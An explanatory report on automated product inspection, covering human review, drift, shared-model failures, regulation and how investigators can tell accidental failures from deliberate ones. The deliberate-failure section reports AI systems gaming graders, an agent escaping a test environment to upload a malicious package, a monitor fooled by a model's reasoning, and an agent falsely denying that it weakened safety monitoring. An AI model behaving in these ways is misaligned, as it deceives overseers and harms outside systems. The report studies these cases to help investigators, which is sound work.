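Ending human review does more harm when the reviewers were catching more of the defects the machine missed. If they caught 90% of them, ending the review multiplies the number of defects that get through by ten, but if they caught 20%, it multiplies that number by only 1.25. This applies only to review of items the machine passed, because someone who checks only its rejects never sees the defects it missed.

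The formula treats the miss rate as fixed. Drift can raise it, and then it also matters how soon anyone notices.

### What a late discovery adds

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 units a day, of which 0.1%, or ten, are defective. The machine normally misses 2% of the defective ones, but drift raises that to 30%, so it passes three a day. If reviewers catch 60% of these and the company discovers the problem after one day, about 1.2 defective units escape. If no one reviews the machine's decisions and the company takes 60 days to discover the problem, 180 escape.

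That is 150 times as many. The drop in catches multiplies the number by 2.5 and the longer delay multiplies it by 60, so the result depends mostly on whether the two delays are realistic.

One day is a little optimistic. Before the drift, reviewers who examine every passed unit find a defective one about every eight days. Afterward they find 1.8 a day on average. If the company investigates whenever they find at least two in a day, it will have a false alarm about every five months and a 54% chance of noticing the drift each day, so it will take about two days on average to notice. It will take much longer if nobody counts what the reviewers find. Sixty days is plausible for a company that waits for complaints, especially if customers rarely notice the fault.

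A long delay also widens the recall. If the company can't tell which units are defective, it has to recall everything it has made since the drift began. After one day that is 10,000 units, many probably still in the warehouse. After 60 days it is 600,000 units. Only about one in 3,300 of those is defective, but customers will already have used some of the defective ones. With a medicine, a recall that large could cause a shortage.

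Two vehicle recalls, neither involving automated inspection, show how the duration of a fault can affect the size of a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E081* (2025) covers 265 brake calipers whose housings a supplier assembled incorrectly over two days in May 2025. Motorcar Parts of America did not file the report until December, but the recall stayed small because the fault had not continued. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V686* (2025), on a fault in camera software, lists 152,657 Ford light trucks from more than two years of production. Late discovery therefore widens a recall mainly when the fault continues until then, as it would with an inspection machine that nobody had corrected.

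Companies can shorten the delay without having people review every item. FDA's *Metal Inclusion*, a chapter of its seafood guidance, recommends a routine for metal detectors, which do not learn from data. The processor sends test pieces through the detector at the start of production, every four hours, whenever conditions such as humidity change, and at the end of the day. If the detector was not operating, the processor holds everything made since it last confirmed the detector worked. If the line above ran around the clock, four hours of production would be about 1,700 units.

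The test pieces have to resemble the real hazard. The FDA warns that a badly calibrated detector set to find a 2 mm ball may miss a steel wire up to 24 mm long, depending on which way the wire points.

### One model in 33 plants

A shared failure is the same error occurring in many places at once because they use the same system. Ford, for example, has inspection cameras in 33 plants. If a hypothetical company with 33 plants used a separate inspection model in each, every model might have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. If the plants all shared one model, it might have a 1% chance of failing everywhere that year.

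| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants affected | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance that at least one plant is affected | 28% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more are affected | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 33 are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

If harm is proportional to the number of plants affected, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. But harm can grow faster than that, because the other plants can often make up the lost production when one stops, but not when they have all stopped. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models a similar effect in farming. In its model, if many farms follow the same faulty recommendation, they all use too much fertilizer or all use too little, and the cost rises with the square of the total imbalance. If the harm from failing plants also rose with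 the square of their number, the shared model's expected harm would be 25 times as high.

When several plants share a model, a bad software update or a new material from a common supplier could cause errors at all of them. Other faults, such as a dirty lens, affect only one plant. A company can reduce the danger from updates by installing them in a few plants first and comparing the results with those from the other plants.

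*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind is less harmful than critics suppose. The paper is mainly about hiring, and it points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one however many algorithms employers use. That part of the argument does not carry over to product safety, because the number of defective products that go undetected is not fixed.

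But they also suggest that a single algorithm might make problems easier to detect and eliminate, which could well be true of inspection. Suppose a failing plant ships three defective units a day, one in 100 leads to a complaint that someone recognizes as a quality problem, and the company acts after five such complaints. If one plant fails, the company takes about 167 days to act, and 500 defective units escape. If all 33 fail together, 500 units still escape, but the company acts after about five days.

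In practice, complaints arrive late. With a 30-day lag, a failure in one plant releases 590 defective units and a shared failure releases 3,470. The expected number released per year is about 195 with separate models and about 35 with a shared model. The shared model therefore does better on average, but a year in which it fails is far worse. Its lower average depends on somebody combining the complaints from all the plants, and the advantage disappears if the company would have discovered a single plant's failure quickly anyway.

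### Do different models fail separately?

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together can contain more information than one. They suggest combining them into a single system, though they are unsure whether this is practical. A manufacturer could do this by passing an item only if two models accept it. If each model misses 2% of defects and their errors are independent, the combined system will miss 0.04%. If half of each model's misses are also misses for the other, it will miss 1%. If the models always miss the same defects, the second adds nothing.

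Much of the evidence on how often models share errors comes from language models answering test questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

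Two more recent papers also found similarities between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. If this holds for inspection, plants that each choose the best model available could have similar weaknesses even if they use different vendors.

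*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), which is closer to visual inspection, tested ten differently designed models that classify each pixel of an image by the light reflected at many wavelengths. In one run all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and they misclassified 1,156 of those in all five runs. Almost all of the 1,779 belonged to two classes, so the cause was probably the images or the training data rather than any one design. The four strongest models shared more errors than the ten did on average.

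Running the same model twice is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that interpret images tried to follow a path through a picture and list its colors in order. When two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong list in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so diversity among models is still possible. But two models from different vendors aren't necessarily independent. A manufacturer should run both on the same known defects and count how many they both miss.

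### The FDA's vial-filling example

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, includes the amount of independent checking in its risk assessment. The assessment combines model influence, which is how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the combined risk, the more evidence a company should have that the model is reliable.

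In one of the FDA's examples, an AI system checks images of every multidose vial of an injectable drug to see whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample before releasing a batch, so the agency rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

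In a contrasting example, AI alone decides which drug trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in the hospital for monitoring. Both ratings are high because the AI decides alone and the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. If the vial manufacturer stopped measuring samples, its AI system would have the same influence, and its risk would presumably become high too. The second check doesn't have to be a person's judgment, as long as it measures the volume without relying on the AI.

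The protection a sample gives depends on how many vials are faulty. The guidance does not specify a sample size in this example, so suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a large batch.

| Share of the batch with the wrong volume | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 88% |

If one of ten filling needles is blocked, the sample will probably reveal it. But for rare, scattered faults, the AI is practically the only check on each vial, so "low influence" seems to understate its role. The two ratings also leave out how long a failure might go undetected and how many plants use the same model, though a footnote mentions that some other risk tools account for detectability.

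The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and no final version appears to have followed. The comment period had closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). In July 2026 the agency's drug center added four new topics to its guidance plans, including how to check AI-based software used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Later that month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of Makary and two senior technology officials had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, though its acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

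### When less review does little harm

The 2.5-fold increase assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the defects the machine misses. A reviewer who catches 80% of all defects may catch a much smaller share of the ones the machine misses, because some defects are hard for both people and machines to detect.

Vision researchers use a statistic called error consistency to measure how much a person's errors overlap with a model's. It is 0 if the two fail on the same images only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always fail on the same ones. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of how well people and models recognize objects in distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. If a reviewer and a machine both have an error rate *p* and their error consistency is *k*, the reviewer catches a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *k*) of the machine's misses. With an error rate of 20%, the reviewer catches 68%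 of them if *k* is 0.15 and 44% if it is 0.45. Ending the review would then multiply the number of undetected defects by about 3.1 or 1.8, compared with 5 if the errors were independent.

These values may not apply to factory defects. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that the overlap varied with the kind of distortion and the type of model. A company would have to measure the overlap by giving its reviewers defects that its own machine has missed.

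If review is only nominal, *c* is close to zero and ending the review barely changes how many defects escape. Ending it might even help, if managers stop counting on it and pay for a real check instead. But managers need to find out beforehand whether the review is nominal, because once nobody re-examines passed items, the recorded number of missed defects falls to zero however many there are. Kasneci and Kasneci describe this kind of failure as weakening the means of noticing and correcting errors. A company that reads the zero as success might then cut its remaining checks.

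Even when a machine is a better choice than a human inspector, it can be worth having a person check the machine's work. Di Francesco and colleagues assumed a perfect inspector in their weld study. At their average failure cost, relying on an inspector who missed more than about 4% of cracks would cost more on cracked welds than relying on the model alone. But adding an inspector who missed 20% as a second check would still save about £1,700 per cracked weld, if the inspector's errors were independent of the model's. The check would cost £350 for every weld, cracked or not, so it would pay for itself if more than about a fifth of the welds were cracked, ignoring the inspector's false alarms.

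Finally, the inspectors might do more good elsewhere, as railroads argue theirs would by checking switches and other equipment that machines check poorly. In the 10,000-unit factory, reviewing everything the machine passes takes about 14 hours a day at five seconds per unit, or roughly two people's work. In a normal year, those two people catch 44 defective units that the machine missed. If the machine also drifts once every two years, and it takes 60 days to notice without review instead of two, about 89 more defective units escape per year on average. The two inspectors would therefore have to prevent about 133 equally harmful defects a year in their new work, or about one every three days, for the change to do no net harm.

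If the factory also ran 100 known defects through the machine each day, it would notice the drift almost immediately. The inspectors would then need to prevent only about 44 defects a year elsewhere, or one every eight days.

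## Was a failure accidental or deliberate, and how can investigators tell?

Drift is an accident, but people can also make an inspection system miss defects on purpose. Suppose a factory discovers that its automated inspection has passed 40 cracked brake parts. The cause might be an honest error, such as a model that never learned to recognize that kind of crack or an engineer who mistyped the threshold. The company or its staff might have manipulated the system to ship more parts. An outsider, such as a hacker or a dishonest supplier, might have tampered with it. Or the system might have been pursuing something other than its assigned goal.

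That last explanation makes no sense for most inspection equipment, such as a scale, which has no goals. A model trained on labeled images can learn the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that learned to recognize the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than the signs of pneumonia in it. But that error was still accidental, because the model had only picked up a misleading clue. The explanation is more realistic for AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out tasks with many steps.

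There is far more evidence of deceit by people, and two cases from the car industry show how it works and how it is discovered.

### Volkswagen and Takata

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States but found that they could not meet the limits on nitrogen oxides with an engine that enough customers would want. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognized the published driving pattern of the official emissions test. During a test, the car stayed within the limits. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much as the rules allowed. The designers intended this behavior, and the software did not learn it from data. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

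In 2014 West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. Also in 2014, engineers made the cheating software better at recognizing a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

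In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars under false statements, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. By May 2025, when a German court convicted four former managers, the company's fines and compensation had passed €33 billion (Euronews, 2025). Carscoops reports that two of the managers received prison sentences, the longer one four and a half years, and the other two suspended sentences. All four could appeal. A final trial, with six more defendants, was under way in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

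Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, falsified test results for its inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas. Some inflators had ruptured during testing or failed to meet carmakers' specifications. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Takata admitted that from about 2000 to 2015 it had invented, removed or altered results in its reports to carmakers. Its executives called this "XX-ing" the data. The carmakers paid more than $1 billion for tens of millions of airbag systems with faulty or substandard inflators.

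By January 2017 investigators had linked ruptured inflators to at least 16 deaths, Fortune (2017) reported. The following month Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the court ordered it to pay $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* (2017). Of this, $850 million was for carmakers' recall costs, $125 million was for injured people, and $25 million was a fine.

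Takata's staff left plenty of written evidence. One engineer wrote "Happy Manipulating!!!" in a 2006 email about test results (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). Investigators could also have detected the falsification from the data. Safety Research & Strategies (2017) explains that it mostly consisted of trimming extreme results, which made the inflators look more consistent than they were. In 100 genuine readings that follow a bell curve, about five should lie more than two standard deviations from the average, and the chance that none will is less than 1%. An investigator who knows the true spread, perhaps from retesting stored inflators, can therefore be suspicious of a report with no extreme values.

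The same organization rejects the plea agreement's claim that carmakers would have refused Takata's inflators, or insisted on repairs, if they had seen the true data. If the organization is right, the carmakers also bear some responsibility.

Road measurements revealed what Volkswagen's cars did outside the official test. A factory can similarly check its inspection system by putting known defects through it unannounced during normal production and comparing the results with those of its scheduled tests. A gap between the results doesn't prove cheating, because the defects in the scheduled test may just have been easier to see. The railroad regulator bans slowing trains just before a measuring run to prevent similar manipulation of test results.

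### What "deliberate" can mean for a machine

Investigators can ask whether a machine acted deliberately, in a limited sense, without settling whether it is conscious. One test is whether it would have acted differently if it had different information about what would earn a reward. If a brake inspection agent passes cracked parts only when its information indicates that the company rewards speed, the reward explains the decision better than a failure to detect the cracks does.

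Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this idea to measure what they call reward-seeking. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish them.

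To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that training made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The effect also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, though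 it varied by task.

These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the experiment deliberately set the grader against the developers. The researchers also say that simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may recognize the test and choose whatever it expects the evaluator to approve of. A factory that tested its agent by telling it "nobody will check this batch" could have the same problem.

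Some evidence comes from four real incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

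In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions.

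Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, adding clues that the internet was real increased how often the model acknowledged this possibility, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the clues. It abandoned its original plan only when a message explicitly stated that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

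Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it has also agreed to an outside investigation by the evaluator METR. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise, which slightly complicates Anthropic's conclusions.

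In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring. None of these cases involved product inspection. They make it reasonable for investigators to consider this explanation when an AI agent can pass products or change settings, but they don't show how often it would be right.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

One clue is whether a system makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from run to run:

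error = bias² + variance.

If the agent passes a cracked part in a share *q* of runs, its average squared error is *q*, of which *q*² is bias and *q*(1 − *q*) is variance. Dividing the variance by the total error gives the scattered share, 1 − *q*. The error is therefore 80% scattered if the agent passes the part in 20% of runs, but only 10% scattered if it passes the part in 90% of runs.

The distinction also affects the remedy. If the factory runs the agent three times and takes the majority verdict, the first part's chance of passing falls from 20% to about 10%, while the second's rises from 90% to 97%.

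Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs of each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that varied from run to run. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but sometimes less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers expect that future failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

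This makes an accidental error somewhat more plausible when an agent fails at a long task. But the tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a capable model toward a badly chosen goal. An inspection agent rewarded for keeping the production line moving would have such a goal.

Consistent failure is not evidence of intent. A camera inspection model that was never trained on a certain kind of crack will usually miss it every time, and a scale set to the wrong limit will keep accepting the same underweight vial.

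### Forty cracked brake parts

Suppose the brake factory uses a camera and a machine-learning model to score each part from 0 to 1. It rejects parts that score 0.5 or more. Most rejects are good parts, so an agent based on a language model rechecks them and passes those it considers false alarms.

The investigators should first check whether 40 misses is unusual. If 2,000 cracked parts went through the system and its tested miss rate was 2%, they should expect 40. If only 500 did, they should expect ten, and chance alone would almost never produce 40. This comparison requires a reliable measurement from before the failure. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action) also makes this point. It describes an AI agent that checks a drug's production records against the limit for the wrong strength of the product. Somebody can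 find and correct that mistake, but random variation has no single fault to fix.

The four explanations lead investigators to expect different things:

| Explanation | Repeat runs | Pattern of errors | Who gained | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The camera model passes the same parts again, or the agent's verdicts vary | One kind of crack, one camera, a gradual decline or no pattern | Nobody in particular | No suspicious changes, or a change with an innocent reason |
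| Manipulation by the company or staff | The system rejects the parts once investigators restore the old settings | Errors cluster around deadlines or production targets | The company, or staff whose bonuses depend on output | An unexplained threshold change, repeated overrides or missing files |
| Tampering by an outsider | A clean copy of the software rejects the parts | Errors affect one supplier's parts or begin after a break-in | A supplier, competitor or extortionist | An unfamiliar login, an altered file or an image of a different part |
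| System pursuing another goal | The agent's verdicts change with information about what earns a reward | More errors where the agent's information suggests that nobody checks | Nobody, though the agent's own score may rise | No human change, but perhaps reasoning about the score |

Suppose all 40 parts scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The log shows that an engineer raised the threshold to 0.8 the evening before a delivery deadline and restored it the next morning. When investigators run the stored images at 0.5, the system rejects every part.

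The investigators now know how the parts got through, but not why the engineer changed the threshold. If a new lamp had raised false rejections from 1% to 15% that evening, the change may have been a careless fix. If false rejections had stayed at 1%, the deadline becomes a more likely reason. They would also need to know whether the engineer told anyone, tested the new setting or later tried to delete the log entry. Even a cluster of errors before deadlines can be innocent, since a faster line may produce blurred images.

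A log entry naming the engineer doesn't prove that the engineer made the change, because an outsider might have stolen the password. An outsider might not even need to log in if the inspection software automatically installs updates from a public library, because they could alter the software by uploading a malicious package there, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

Suppose instead that the threshold never changed and the camera model rejected all 40 parts, so the agent must have passed them. The investigators could run the agent 30 times on each image. If it passes the parts in about 5% of runs, the failures look scattered. An agent with that error rate would pass about 40 of 800 cracked parts, and only about two of those 40 if it checked them again.

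If the agent passes cracked parts in 90% of runs, the investigators should change one thing at a time. For example, its instructions might include a target for the number of parts it recovers. If removing the target lowers the rate to 10%, the target is causing most of the errors. If the rate stays at 90%, the agent may be mistaking cracks for scratches. The investigators should also repeat the test on good parts, because an agent that rejects everything after the change hasn't become better at recognizing cracks.

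If investigators find that a target caused the errors, they still have to determine who chose it. A manager may have set it without realizing that the agent would pass cracked parts to meet it. If the manager knew and left the target in place, the company was using the agent to manipulate its own inspection. A single failure can therefore fit more than one of the four explanations.

Who gained from the failure is the weakest of these clues. Shipping more parts brings in money in the short term whether the failure was accidental or deliberate, so even an honest company will look as though it benefited until the recall begins.

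### The records investigators need

Investigators can make these comparisons only if the company kept the right records for passed parts as well as rejected ones. A company that saved images only of parts the system finally rejected would have none of the 40.

| Record | What investigators can check |
|---|---|
| Input (the original image or measurement) | Whether the crack was visible and whether the image shows the right part |
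| Model version | Whether they are testing the same system that made the decision |
| Threshold and its changes | Who changed it, when, and for what stated reason |
| Score | Whether the system missed the crack or something later overrode it |
| Reviewer's action | Whether a person or an agent changed the verdict |
| Time of each step | Whether a change came before or after the parts passed |

Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends that companies track model versions, settings and the origins of data so they can investigate later incidents. For an AI agent, investigators also need a record of its instructions, actions and any reasoning it wrote down. That reasoning can mislead both people and software. In Anthropic's tests, a monitoring program missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

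The stated reason for a change can also be false, as Volkswagen's was for its 2014 update. A company should test the system on the same set of known defects before and after each change and save both results. If someone claims that a new threshold only reduces false alarms, the test will show how many more cracked parts it lets through.

Investigators can also check the records against one another. A camera model should give almost the same score when it is rerun on the same image with the same model version and settings. If the log lists 0.31 and a repeat run gives 0.72, somebody may have replaced the image, changed the log or recorded the wrong version.

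These checks are worth little if the people under investigation can edit all the records. Volkswagen, for example, pleaded guilty to obstruction over destroyed documents. The factory could send a daily copy of its log to a separate department or an outside body. Or it could send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. At 10,000 parts a day and 5 megabytes an image, a year of images is about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

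### When intent matters in law

The factory should recall the cracked brake parts regardless of why they passed inspection, because they are equally dangerous to drivers. An injured driver may not have to prove intent, since strict liability does not depend on it. But the cause affects how many parts the factory should recall. If someone raised the threshold for one night, the factory may need to recall only that night's production. If the model has never been able to recognize this kind of crack, the recall may have to cover everything produced since the factory installed it.

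Intent matters most in criminal cases. Takata was convicted of wire fraud, so the case against it rested on its lies to carmakers rather than on the danger of the inflators alone. A company can form an intention only through people, and Takata accepted responsibility for what executives had done within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

Some failures also fall between an accident and a deliberate fraud. Fortune (2025) reports that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a fine and a suspended sentence in 2023 after admitting to fraud by negligence. Some offenses require no intent. In the United States, shipping an adulterated drug can be a misdemeanor even if nobody meant to do it, and can be a felony if there was intent to defraud or mislead.

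Courts do not prosecute software, so if an AI agent passed the brake parts to get a higher score, a prosecutor would have to look at what people at the factory or its vendor knew and what they did about it. Timing is often central. Senior Takata executives knew about some of the false reports by 2009, but the company disciplined nobody until 2015. The Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* lists how long the fraud lasted and the involvement of executives among the reasons the department did not treat the company more leniently.

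The same company can therefore be innocent of a failure at first and guilty later. If the brake factory's managers learn on March 1 that the agent is passing cracked parts, and they keep shipping them as inspected until March 20, the March shipments would be much harder to defend than the February ones, which may have been an honest mistake.

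## Which duties does a company keep when software makes the decision?

Safety law generally places duties on the company that makes or sells a product, and the company keeps them when it delegates a decision to software. It must still approve the procedures the software follows, show that the software works, and report dangerous defects on time. The reporting duty is the hardest to apply because the deadline can depend on what the company knew, and sometimes the only warning is an alert that nobody has read.

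### The Purolea letter

FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. According to the FDA's April 2 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product, and nobody had adequately reviewed the results. Purolea had also shipped drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. When investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

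The rule the FDA applied dates from 1978. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality control unit must approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, no matter who or what drafted it. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

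Taken literally, that would require a person to approve every verdict when a machine inspects a million vials. The FDA probably doesn't mean this, since the same rules let automatic equipment do much of the work if the company checks the equipment. More likely, a person must approve the specification and the procedure, including the threshold, and the machine may then apply them. If an agent rewrote its inspection procedure, a person would have to approve each new version.

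In the letter, the FDA also reminds Purolea that the agency regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its drugs regardless of its agreements with them. Since the agency does not let a manufacturer blame a testing laboratory, it would be odd for it to let one blame a software vendor.

The case is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is in a drug factory, because the FDA might well have sent Purolea a warning letter even without the AI. Investigators also found insects, filth and leaves, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and did not properly test ingredients prone to a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. It also sold remedies for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved. The public version of the letter doesn't include the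 agents' names or indicate whether the documents they wrote contained errors. A competent reviewer would probably have noticed the missing validation, but it isn't clear that Purolea had one. By April the company had stopped production, though some of its products were still in distribution.

A warning letter gives the agency's view of the law, and no court has tested this one.

### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

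European regulators are writing more specific rules. *Annex 22*, published by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, is a draft addition to the EU's manufacturing rules. It covers machine-learning models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It does not cover a scale with a fixed limit.

In critical uses, the draft allows only models that stop learning before they go into service and always give the same output for the same input. It therefore excludes language models, which it mentions by name. A company could still use them for less important work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking the output.

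A permitted model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company first has to measure how well its human inspectors perform. In See's test, inspectors of precision parts missed 15% of the defective ones. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than that, a company would need to run at least 19 defective parts through it without a miss. The draft also expects enough test items for each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. See's parts had eight types of defect, so the company would need at least 152 defective parts. A model that misses only 5% of defects would catch all 19 of one type just 38% of the time, so a sensible company would test more parts and allow for a few misses.

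See's inspectors also rejected 35% of the good parts. A model that missed 10% of defects but rejected 40% of good parts would be better than the inspectors at catching defects but worse at accepting good parts. The draft would have companies set criteria for each measure, but it doesn't explain how to handle a trade-off between them.

The company must keep test data away from the people who train the model. If a small company cannot fully separate the people who train the model from those who see the test data, an employee who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. Vials used in training generally cannot be used again in the final test, and the draft discourages companies from generating test data with AI.

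When a model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" instead of pass or fail. Even then, no person would review defects that the model passes with confidence.

The draft also lets companies test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. In a critical process, someone may have to check every output.

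A company can check every AI output and still miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Staff did not notice that one site never received a "high" until they compared several months of ratings. The company had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When descriptions lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated problems low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

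### Should the rules exclude language models?

The draft's exclusion of language models from critical uses may not survive. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and industry groups asked it to allow the models in those uses under a strict risk assessment (EMA, 2026). In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU's group of medicine-factory inspectors, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its effect on patients and products instead of by whether it gives the same output for the same input.

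The agency held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists what the agency asked the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the annex's expected publication date. As of November 4, the annex was still a draft.

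The best case for the exclusion comes from someone who thinks its fate hardly matters. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, goes through the draft's controls and finds four that a company could not easily apply to a language model:

- The company can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data, because it doesn't know what the vendor used.
- The model's explanation of a decision is more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the decision.
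- A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the statement is true.
- A vendor that hosts the model may change it without the company noticing.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. The draft allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. Last week's complaints can't have been in the training data of a model trained last year, although very similar ones might have been. A company can prevent unannounced changes by running its own fixed copy of a model whose weights are public. The lack of a trustworthy confidence score is harder to fix. Running the model several times and comparing the answers exposes errors that vary between runs, but not errors the model makes every time.

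The first argument against the exclusion is that repeatable outputs needn't be accurate. A camera model that misses the same crack every time passes the draft's repeatability test. Drapeau adds that people give different answers on different days, and that drug factories manage this by training staff, monitoring them and naming someone responsible. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the international association of drug companies, calls the draft too prescriptive and suggests that regulators may hold software to a higher standard than people. IFPMA wants companies to measure human performance so that people and software can meet the same standard.

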